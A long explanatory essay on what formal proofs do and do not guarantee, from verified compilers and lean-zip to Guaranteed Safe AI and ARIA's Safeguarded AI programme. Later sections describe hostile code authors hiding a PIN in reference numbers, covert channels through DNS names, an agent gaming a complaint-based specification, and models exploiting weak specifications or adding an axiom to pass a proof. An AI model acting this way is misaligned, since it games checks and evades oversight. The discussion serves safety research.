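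A more permissive policy can also block legitimate work. Suppose an agent may delete file B once under one permission and file A once under another, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. If an administrator extends the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, so the agent can no longer delete B but can delete A a second time. Agenra therefore treats safety and the preservation of existing workflows as separate properties. On 51 policy changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote, its checks certified all 21 that preserved the workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. Raising the limit on messages to Alice from one to two also passes the workflow check, because every old workflow still runs, but the application's owner has to decide whether she may receive the report twice.

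## What proved software can still get wrong

A proof about a program, or about the layer around it, is a proof about a mathematical model. The bank's customers use a compiled program on a physical machine, and the proved properties carry over to that machine only if a chain of assumptions holds:

| Link | What the proof assumes | A failure in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Source semantics | The verifier's model of the programming language matches the real language | The model allows whole numbers of any size, but the program stores 32 bits, so a very large balance turns negative |
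| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code does | The compiled version of a check accepts a negative amount |
| Runtime library | Supporting code, such as memory allocation, works as described | The library reserves too little memory, and a write spills over into the balances |
| Operating system | System calls behave as the model describes | The power fails between two disk writes, and 30 units are missing after the restart |
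| Hardware | The processor follows its manual, and memory keeps what the program stored | A memory fault flips one bit of a balance |
| Configuration | The bank runs the proved version, set up as the proof expects | A wrong file permission lets a maintenance script edit the balances |
| Users | Callers outside the proved code respect the preconditions | A web form passes on a negative amount that nothing checks |

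Engineers can reduce how much people have to trust by proving more of the system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich removed the need to trust the compiler by proving their theorem about xv6's machine code. *Granite* (2026) does something similar for hardware by proving that a processor design obeys a contract of about 700 lines, which describes what a set of RISC-V instructions compute and leak. People still have to trust the contract, the models of memory and the outside world, Rocq's kernel, and the program that writes the design out in a hardware language.

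Proofs about separate parts of a system don't automatically combine into a proof about the whole. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) describes a verified driver and a verified compiler for the language Pancake, but no single theorem yet covers both. The developers also trust an unverified linker, which joins the driver to other code. A proof that covers only a design leaves even more unverified. Antithesis, which sells testing software, makes this point about Raft, a protocol that lets several servers agree on a sequence of operations. A formal specification shows that the core design is sound, but programmers still have to turn it into production code.

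### The lean-zip case

The compression library zlib is part of countless programs. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how his colleague Kim Morrison had Claude convert it to Lean with little human guidance. Claude first wrote a readable implementation, called lean-zip, which passed zlib's existing tests. It then proved theorems about the code, of which this is the most important:

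for every compression level and all data shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes: decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The limit is 1024³ bytes, or about a gigabyte. Claude's proof relies on a bounded number of steps, known as fuel, and the limit ensures there is enough. De Moura explains that the limit has nothing to do with compression, and he thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. As it stands, the theorem guarantees nothing about larger files. It also covers only compressed data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, but an attacker can send bytes that no compressor would write.

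In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. He describes the experiment in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on his blog kirancodes. He gave a Claude agent the code without its theorems and documentation, because an agent that knew the code was verified might have given up early. He also removed an optional link to the original C library so that the agent would test only the Lean version.

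The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including decompression and the reading of ZIP and tar archives. It used builds that report memory errors, and it wrote 48 further test files modelled on known attacks on zlib. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code, but it had found two other bugs. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either one.

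The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, this sum was too large for a 64-bit processor and came out as 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes but let the program read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them, which could overwrite the memory that followed. Every version of Lean 4 had this bug. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April, and such a request now produces an out-of-memory error.

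The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that unpacks archives. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the file. A tiny file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed the program. An attacker could use such files to disable a service that unpacks archives.

Nobody had proved anything about the archive code. The round-trip theorem starts with bytes that are already in memory, so it does not involve ZIP headers. The runtime was outside the proof because Lean's logic does not include the C++ code that reserves memory. In the logic, creating an array of bytes always succeeds, however long the array is. No theorem about lean-zip could therefore have revealed the overflow, even though every such theorem relies on that C++ code once the program runs.

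### A compiler and three distributed systems

Yang, Chen and colleagues had seen the same pattern years earlier, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They built a tool called Csmith that writes random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

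Six bugs in CompCert, the verified compiler, made it produce wrong code. All six were in its unverified front end, which reads and prepares the source. For example, CompCert got the comparison −1 <= 1 wrong in one function because it treated the numbers as unsigned. Partly in response, its main developer extended the proof to cover such type conversions.

Two further bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, which doesn't fit into the 16 bits available for it. The description had left out this limit, on the assumption that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject numbers that are too large, which it did here. The researchers also found a few crashes. But they found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle part, which contains the proved optimisations, after about six years of processor time.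 They found such bugs in the middle part of every other compiler they tested.

In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, report 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
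| Shim layer, the code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Servers crash, hang or return wrong data |
| Tools used to run the verification | 3 | Incorrect programs may pass |
| Specifications and test conditions | 2 | The proof guarantees less than users expect |
| The protocols themselves | 0 | |

Most of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the operating system or the network. Verdi's server relied on a single system call to return a client's whole request, and it crashed when the call returned only part of it. Verdi also saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 operations, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. If the server temporarily couldn't open the snapshot, for instance because too many files were open, it treated the snapshot as missing and answered clients as if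 the earlier operations had never happened.

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. This is impressive, because they looked specifically for such bugs during more than eight months of work, and mature unverified systems have many. They did not look for bugs in the operating systems, the core of the verifiers or the hardware, so their study does not show how often those parts fail.

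### Recent evidence from libraries

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries with verified parts. Nine were in unverified code. One of these, a mix-up in the order of bytes, caused decryption failures in the messaging system Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof about how the program converts data into bytes. When a specification is wrong, the proof no longer shows that the program is correct, though the program may still be correct.

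Bhargavan (2026), a developer of libcrux, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* in February that nobody had yet found a bug in the library's verified code. That was before Kobeissi's revised paper of June, which includes the four cases above. Bhargavan also reviews nine years of HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the small unverified parts, for example when they ran the library on types of computer that the developers had not tested.

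Proved software can also fail when the proof covers only one way of using a library. Anthropic and an organisation called Theorem built OSS-Verify, which proves that open-source libraries don't crash. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system takes its specifications from fuzz harnesses, small programs that developers wrote to feed generated inputs to a library. Claude proves in Rocq that a harness doesn't crash on any input below 64 MB, so the proof covers only that harness's use of the library. The system has processed 239 harnesses from 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs.

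A harness usually calls the library's functions in one fixed order. Lim and colleagues constructed an example in which the harness opens a stream of data, reads from it once and closes it. The read function limits each request to the total length of the stream instead of the length remaining. With a stream of 64 bytes, one read of 40 bytes works. A second read of 40 bytes starts at position 40, where only 24 bytes remain, and runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness never reads twice, so the proof succeeds even though the library contains a memory fault that an ordinary client would trigger.

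Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls, so that a proof covers every client that follows the rules. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries. These harnesses are harder to prove because the proof has to cover sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls.

### Failures that break no assumption

Software can cause harm even when the proof and everything it relies on are correct. Suppose the ledger checks a customer's four-digit PIN from left to right and stops at the first wrong digit. A proof shows that it accepts the PIN exactly when all four digits match. But a guess with a correct first digit takes slightly longer to fail. Someone who can measure the difference needs at most ten attempts per digit, or 40 in all, instead of up to 10,000. The proof remains valid because the specification covers only the answer, not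 how long it takes.

The program can avoid this leak by always comparing all four digits, and de Moura points out that a proof can establish this if the specification requires it. But the proof also has to cover the compiled program. According to Bhargavan, compilers sometimes turn code that always takes the same time into code that branches on a secret. The developers of libcrux try to prevent this with coding rules, but they don't prove that the compiled program has no such leaks.

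Proved programs can also run out of memory. Verdi has a proved function that collects the log entries a server missed while it was offline. The function calls itself once per entry, and each call uses some of the stack, a limited area of memory. Fonseca and colleagues found that it crashed the leading server when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The remaining servers would then choose a new leader, which could crash in the same way. The proof that the function computes the right list is correct, but it doesn't rule out the crash because Rocq's logic doesn't model the stack.

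Correct components can also interact badly. De Moura argues that components compose safely when each has a proof against a shared specification, but this holds only for the properties in that specification, and components often depend on each other in ways it leaves out. Suppose the bank's app resends a payment until it receives a confirmation, and the ledger carries out every valid request. Each meets its own specification. If the network loses the confirmation of a transfer of 30, the app sends the request again, and the customer pays 60. The ledger's invariant still holds, because no balance is negative and the total hasn't changed. The bank needs a requirement spanning both components that each payment happens at most once.

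The simplest failure of this kind is carrying out a request from the wrong person. The full contract of transfer fixes exactly how the two balances change, but it doesn't restrict who can request the transfer. If a thief orders a transfer of 30 from Alice's account to his own, the function subtracts 30 from her balance and adds 30 to his, as proved.

The bank can add the requester to the contract:

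```
  requires requester == owner(a)
```

A proof can show that the ledger moves Alice's money only when the requester is Alice. But the ledger gets the requester's identity from the login system. If a thief has her password, the login system identifies him as Alice, and the precondition holds. It also holds if he persuades her by phone to send the money herself. The proof ties the transfer only to an account name, so people still have to check that the request comes from the account's owner and that she genuinely wants to pay.

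### Deliberate flaws in unspecified behaviour

A verifier accepts any program that meets the specification, even if the program does harm in ways the specification doesn't cover. An honest programmer's mistakes escape the specification only by chance, but a hostile author, human or AI, can deliberately choose the most harmful program that the verifier will accept.

Suppose every transfer has a reference number, which appears on the receiver's statement, and the specification requires only that no two transfers share a number. An honest author would count upwards, but a hostile one could count upwards in the leading digits and put the payer's PIN in the last four. Anyone who receives a payment and knows the trick can then read the payer's PIN. The numbers are still all different and every balance is correct, so a test that checks both would find nothing wrong.

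Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a real system, IronFleet. Its servers recognise repeated requests and carry them out only once, but the specification did not require this. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification, even though it could make a payment twice if the network duplicated the request. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that, in their view, the property they had proved doesn't include executing requests only once. Users who assumed it did would have relied on a guarantee that didn't exist.

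A hostile author can also exploit mismatches between the source code and the verifier's model of it. libcrux's developers use hax to translate Rust into F*, the language of their proofs. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examines the 35 phases of this translation and identifies several kinds of gap that could let insecure code pass as verified. In that case the specification may be complete, but the proof is about a different program from the one that is deployed.

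De Moura recommends formal specifications as a defence against attackers who tamper with an AI model's training, because a specification defines correct behaviour independently of the model and a proof, he adds, cannot be gamed. This is true only of the behaviour the specification covers, so an attacker would naturally target the rest. A team can leave attackers fewer options. If the specification requires each reference number to be one higher than the last, the code's author cannot choose a number that hides a PIN. If the specification is a reference program, as de Moura also suggests, the author cannot change the results but can still vary the running time and memory use. The bank can also run the code in a sandbox that has no access to PINs.

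### Where the bugs were

One could conclude that proofs are pointless, since verified software still crashes, leaks secrets and loses data. The studies above don't support that conclusion:

| Software | Bugs in unproved code or tools | Bugs in specifications, models or proofs |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert (2011) | 6 | 2 |
| Three distributed systems (2017) | 14 | 2 |
| lean-zip (2026) | 2 | none reported |
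| libcrux and hpke-rs (2026) | 9 | 4 |

The CompCert row leaves out the crashes. The 14 bugs in the distributed systems include the stack overflow, which happened while a proved function was running. In the first three cases, the researchers found no proved code that violated the property proved about it.

The CompCert result is the most convincing, because Yang and colleagues used the same test programs on unverified compilers and found many bugs in their counterparts to the parts CompCert's developers had proved correct. The result doesn't cover all of C, however, because Csmith, which generated the programs, leaves out some features, such as floating-point numbers and recursion.

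The lean-zip result is weaker evidence for proofs. Gopinathan didn't fuzz the original zlib under the same conditions. Lean's language rules also prevent most memory faults, even in programs with no proofs, and the Claude agent credited Lean's type system. The experiment therefore shows that lean-zip is robust, but not how much the round-trip proof contributed.

Reviewers can use even an incomplete proof to decide where to look for bugs. HACL* has about 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code, and 1,800 lines of unverified C. Most of the bugs that Bhargavan describes were in the unverified C, which is short enough for a small team to read and test thoroughly. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in interface code that was also small, typically a few hundred lines.

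Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's company, complains that libcrux's developers attributed a bug to an internal component outside the proof, although the whole library gave wrong results. The complaint is fair, because people choose a library as a whole, and a user whose messages fail to decrypt is not helped by learning that the bug was in an unverified part. Developers who call a product verified should therefore state which modules and properties the proofs cover. Kobeissi compared libcrux with AWS's verified cryptographic code and found the same kinds of failure in both. The projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they reran the proofs after each change.

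### Testing, fuzzing and monitoring

Testing is most useful for the parts of a system that a proof does not cover. After their study, Fonseca and colleagues built tools that test a proof's assumptions rather than the proved code. Three small programs use Verdi's shim layer directly to check whether messages between servers arrive unchanged, whether messages from clients do, and whether the log survives a restart. Another tool simulates adverse conditions by duplicating and reordering network packets, interrupting disk writes, and making system calls fail at random.

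The tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs, including every shim bug except the stack overflow. The researchers designed the tools after finding these bugs, so the figure is flattering and doesn't predict how many unknown bugs the tools would find elsewhere. But testers can apply the method to other systems by testing each assumption a proof makes about the environment. For the ledger, a tester could cut the power at every point during a transfer and check that the total is still right after the restart.

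Comparing several compilers, as Csmith does, can also reveal mistakes in the formal models. Regehr, who co-wrote the Csmith study, notes that people who want more confidence in CompCert could examine its formal descriptions of C and the processor in detail. They could instead compare its output with that of other compilers. The proof checker will accept a proof that relies on a wrong description of the processor, but the compiled program will give a wrong answer.

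Proofs also find bugs that fuzzing misses. Some of the bugs OSS-Verify found appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom try. But fuzzing needs no model of the machine and exercises the real runtime. The lean-zip fuzzing experiment took one weekend and exposed a fault that had been in every version of Lean 4.

Some faults will get past both, so the running system needs its own checks. When Lean's developers fixed the overflow, they also added checks to similar memory calculations, so that any overflow they had overlooked would crash the program instead of corrupting its data. Fonseca and colleagues suggest monitoring the memory use of proved components and comparing it with what their developers expect. If a server's stack grew with every missed request, the developers could then notice well before the 500,000th.

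The bank can also check the ledger's invariant every night by adding up all balances and comparing the total with T. A mismatch means something went wrong, whether the cause was a memory fault, a script with the wrong permissions or a bug in the compiler. The check can't undo the damage, and it misses errors that leave the total unchanged, such as the thief's transfer from Alice's account. To catch and undo such a transfer, the bank has to look for unusual payments, ask the customer about them, and be able to reverse a transfer that the ledger carried out correctly.

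## Extending proof from software to the behaviour of an AI system

The bank's proof covers how the ledger moves money, but not whether a thief has talked Alice into sending it. Some researchers want proofs to cover such harms too when an AI system causes them. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed that computers, drones and DNA synthesis machines should refuse to act until they have checked a proof that the action is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned this and several related proposals into a general scheme. They argue that tests can expose dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out, so developers of the riskiest systems should have to provide quantitative guarantees.

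### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The scheme has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, including how uncertain those effects are.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

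Ordinary software verification already has a specification and a verifier, but it relates a program's inputs only to its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues want to relate inputs to outcomes. If a program's output is "open valve 3", the outcome might be that a tank overflows. A proof about the tank therefore needs a model of the pipes and water.

The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier checks each output before it takes effect. Researchers call a component that does this a gatekeeper. It resembles a reference monitor, except that its rules can concern an action's consequences.

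Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that matches people at most tasks). They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a safety property can't be proved from the axioms, some situation compatible with the axioms violates it. A powerful AI system might find that situation and exploit it. The argument works for a computer that the axioms describe completely, although the proof may be too long for anyone to find. Axioms for a laboratory with people in it leave much undescribed, so the violating situation may be one that could never occur, and the lack of a proof may show only that the description is incomplete.

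### From a buffer to serious harm

How much the world model has to contain depends on the property:

| Statement | What someone must model | Who could check the model |
|---|---|---|
| This function never writes outside its buffer | The programming language or the processor's instructions | Compiler and hardware engineers |
| This agent never sends data to an unapproved address | Every route by which data can leave the machine, and the list of approved addresses | Security engineers for the routes, the agent's owner for the list |
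| This agent never causes serious harm | People, institutions and nature, as well as the meaning of "harm" and "cause" | Many kinds of expert for separate parts, and nobody for the whole |

The buffer proof covers all inputs, so nobody has to predict who will call the function or why. Engineers can compare the processor model with the processor's manual and real chips, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for xv6.

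A proof like the one about PocketFlow can show that the framework refuses to send data to any address outside an approved list, whatever the agent's language model outputs. Finding every route by which data could leave is harder. For example, looking up a web address sends the name to another computer, so an agent could hide a secret in the name it looks up. Engineers can list and close such routes because people built the network. The proof doesn't cover what an approved recipient does with the data.

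Now suppose the agent advises Alice by email to move her savings into shares. Whether this harms her depends on her other money, whether she follows the advice and what the market does next. Whether the agent caused the harm depends on what she would have done without the email, which nobody can observe. Engineers cannot make a person simple enough to model, as they can with a network.

### Models that are accurate without being exact

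Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal verification for parts of their systems, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

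Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, replied to critics in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which points out that a model can be accurate without being exact. Suppose a controller has to keep a tank below 50 degrees. It reads the temperature once a minute and switches the heater off at 46 or above. The engineers don't know how fast the tank heats up, only that it never gains more than 3 degrees a minute. In the worst case, the tank is just under 46 at one reading and just under 49 at the next, when the heater goes off. The proof holds for every heating rate up to 3 degrees a minute, so the engineers don't have to predict the actual rate. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything the real system can do and usually more.

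The approach depends on that limit being right. If a blocked pipe lets the tank gain 5 degrees in a minute, it can pass 50 even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this kind of doubt. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this comes to about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. People also have to estimate ε from past observations, and a capable AI system may steer into situations those observations didn't include. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same criticism of safety tests, so a world model reduces the problem only where people have better grounds to trust the model than to trust the tests.

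One remedy is to verify only a short period at a time. In a design Ammann describes, an advanced controller runs the system only while a simpler backup controller could still return it to safety. The verifier checks about two steps ahead, and the backup takes over if recovery would otherwise become impossible. A runtime monitor also compares predictions with observations and switches to the backup when they diverge. The safety guarantee is conditional, and the monitor can detect that the condition has failed. This answers an objection from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that produced the 2024 proposal. He argued in a comment on Ammann's article that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The remedy suits a tank or a car, which can usually reach a safe state, but it doesn't help with an email that Alice has already read.

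Human behaviour is difficult to bound in this way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could allow a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. A set wide enough to be certain of covering everything Alice might do would include sending her savings to a stranger who asks, so hardly any message to her would be provably safe. A narrower set makes proofs possible, but then someone has to show that real people never act outside it. Ammann accepts that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds goes further and rejects the idea that useful sound overapproximations are feasible at all. The tank is a counterexample to that general claim, but his objection is stronger when applied to people.

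Other objections concern whether a proof applies to a physical object. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This is probably the smaller worry. Dalrymple and colleagues note that today's theories are reliable in many domains, and that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures, but acknowledges that the buyer also has to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

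### DNA as a test case

Both sides use DNA synthesis as an example. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the virus inside a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann replies that a narrower question is enough. A virus has to enter human cells to infect anyone, so a checker could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and reject any that might let it in. Because this rule is conservative, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. She concedes that the full plan is too hard for current technology. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that modelling of this kind requires quantum chemistry and is wildly beyond the state of the art.

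Omohundro gives a simpler answer in a comment on Ammann's article. He says that he and Tegmark never proposed judging automatically which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes only those. However, he and Tegmark wrote in 2023 that AI systems for biochemical design would synthesise only what was "provably safe for humans". The 2024 proposal also includes an agent that verifies whether a sequence's risk stays below a set limit.

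Omohundro's version is much more practical because it replaces a statement about harm with one like the rule about approved addresses. Engineers could prove most of it with existing methods, apart from the physical security of the machine. The board still has to decide which sequences are dangerous without help from the proof.

### Harm that resists definition

Even a perfect world model would not settle what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague term with disputed borderline cases. They consider requiring that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a black-box system. A measurable substitute can fail once a system optimises for it. If the bank defined harmful advice as advice that leads to complaints, its agent could meet the specification by discouraging customers from complaining. Dickson adds that a genuine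 photograph can mislead out of context, so requiring every statement to be true would not be enough to rule out misinformation.

Proponents have two main replies. One is to train a neural network to classify situations as harmful or not, and to use its output in the formal specification. The proof then guarantees only that the network won't classify the outcome as harmful, so any mistake the network makes becomes part of the guarantee. The other is to choose domains with agreed limits, such as the safe operating range of a power grid. That reply is stronger, because engineers wrote down such limits long before AI, but it excludes many uses of AI. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety.

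Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about narrow, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but about powerful general AI when they explain why the work matters. Ammann answers that many narrow applications can add up, and that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue AI system could do. Her answer is convincing for attacks on software and machines. It doesn't address an AI system that achieves its goals by persuading people, although she names the exploitation of human psychology among the dangers the approach should contain.

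The two sides also disagree about what advocates promised. Dickson wrote that advocates mostly expect failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that the 2024 proposal allows specifications with probabilities of harm and doesn't depend on a zero rate. He is right about that paper, but Dickson's description better fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of AI systems that provably never lie or escape.

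### AI help with the models

Dickson expected AI to speed up theorem proving but not the modelling and specification that come before it. He thought AI would help with those only once it reached superintelligence, which would be too late. Ammann expected that help sooner. She wants AI assistants to draft parts of a model, suggest corrections and produce surprising examples that reveal gaps, while human experts audit the result.

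The xv6 and VeriContest proofs show that the hope about theorem proving has largely come true for software. There is less evidence about modelling, and in the xv6 project people had to choose the abstractions and correct errors in the model of the machine. Computers are also unusually easy to model because their makers publish manuals, which don't exist in any comparable form for a market or a patient.

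### Safeguarded AI changes course

Dalrymple also set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). An early call for applicants, Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, describes the goal as a gatekeeper that would provide the kind of guarantees people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on such guarantees. One team has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains after interviewing more than 80 people in the industry.

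The programme has since moved towards software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI for the gatekeeper because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for projects that control physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, that work was based on the assumption, since proved wrong, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

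Dalrymple is now an adviser, and Ammann has taken over as director. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18 million from the cancelled strand into open-source tools that let AI agents build and check formal models. It also says that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA is now giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Ammann still hopes the work will reach energy grids and medical devices, but the programme ends in 2027.

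ARIA attributed the change to timing and politics rather than a failed experiment, so it doesn't refute the original idea. But the programme's results will now mostly concern software, where few people doubted that proofs were possible. Hatfield-Dodds called the approach vaporware in 2025 and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied, fairly at the time, that the proposal was less than a year old. The cancelled round would have been an obvious opportunity for a demonstration.

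### What proved code shows about the model that wrote it

Tegmark and Omohundro stress that people can check a proof whether or not the AI system that wrote it is aligned (pursues what people want). For the same reason, a valid proof is no evidence of alignment. If a model has written a thousand proved functions for the bank, the bank knows that those functions meet their specifications, but not what the model will tell a customer who asks about a loan or what it will do when a specification is weak. Tan's model learned to exploit weak specifications while learning to write verified code, and one of the xv6 agents added an axiom to get past a difficult proof.

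People also need some trust in the AI systems that help them write models and specifications, because no checker can detect that an assistant has left out an important case. Ammann lists as an open question how much AI's usefulness in this work depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

Researchers can prove properties of the trained model itself for small neural networks, by tracking the range of every value. For example, if x and y both lie between 0 and 1, a unit that computes 2x − y gives a result between −1 and 2, and the next layer starts from that range. Omohundro doubts that this is practical for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Ammann largely agrees that the numbers inside such models are intractable to reason about, and says that Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't attempt it. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped instead to extract what a network has learned and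 rewrite it as ordinary code, which people could then verify and run in its place. The code would still need a specification, and they acknowledge that an AI system that can explain all its own knowledge this way may already have to be an AGI.

The bank can still limit how much hidden information an untrusted model conveys through its answers. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that an answer is the only correct one. The model can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. If k answers are acceptable, it can convey up to log₂(k + 1) bits. The four free digits in the hostile author's reference numbers leave 10,000 choices, or about 13 bits. A letter to a customer has so many acceptable wordings that the limit would be too high to be useful.
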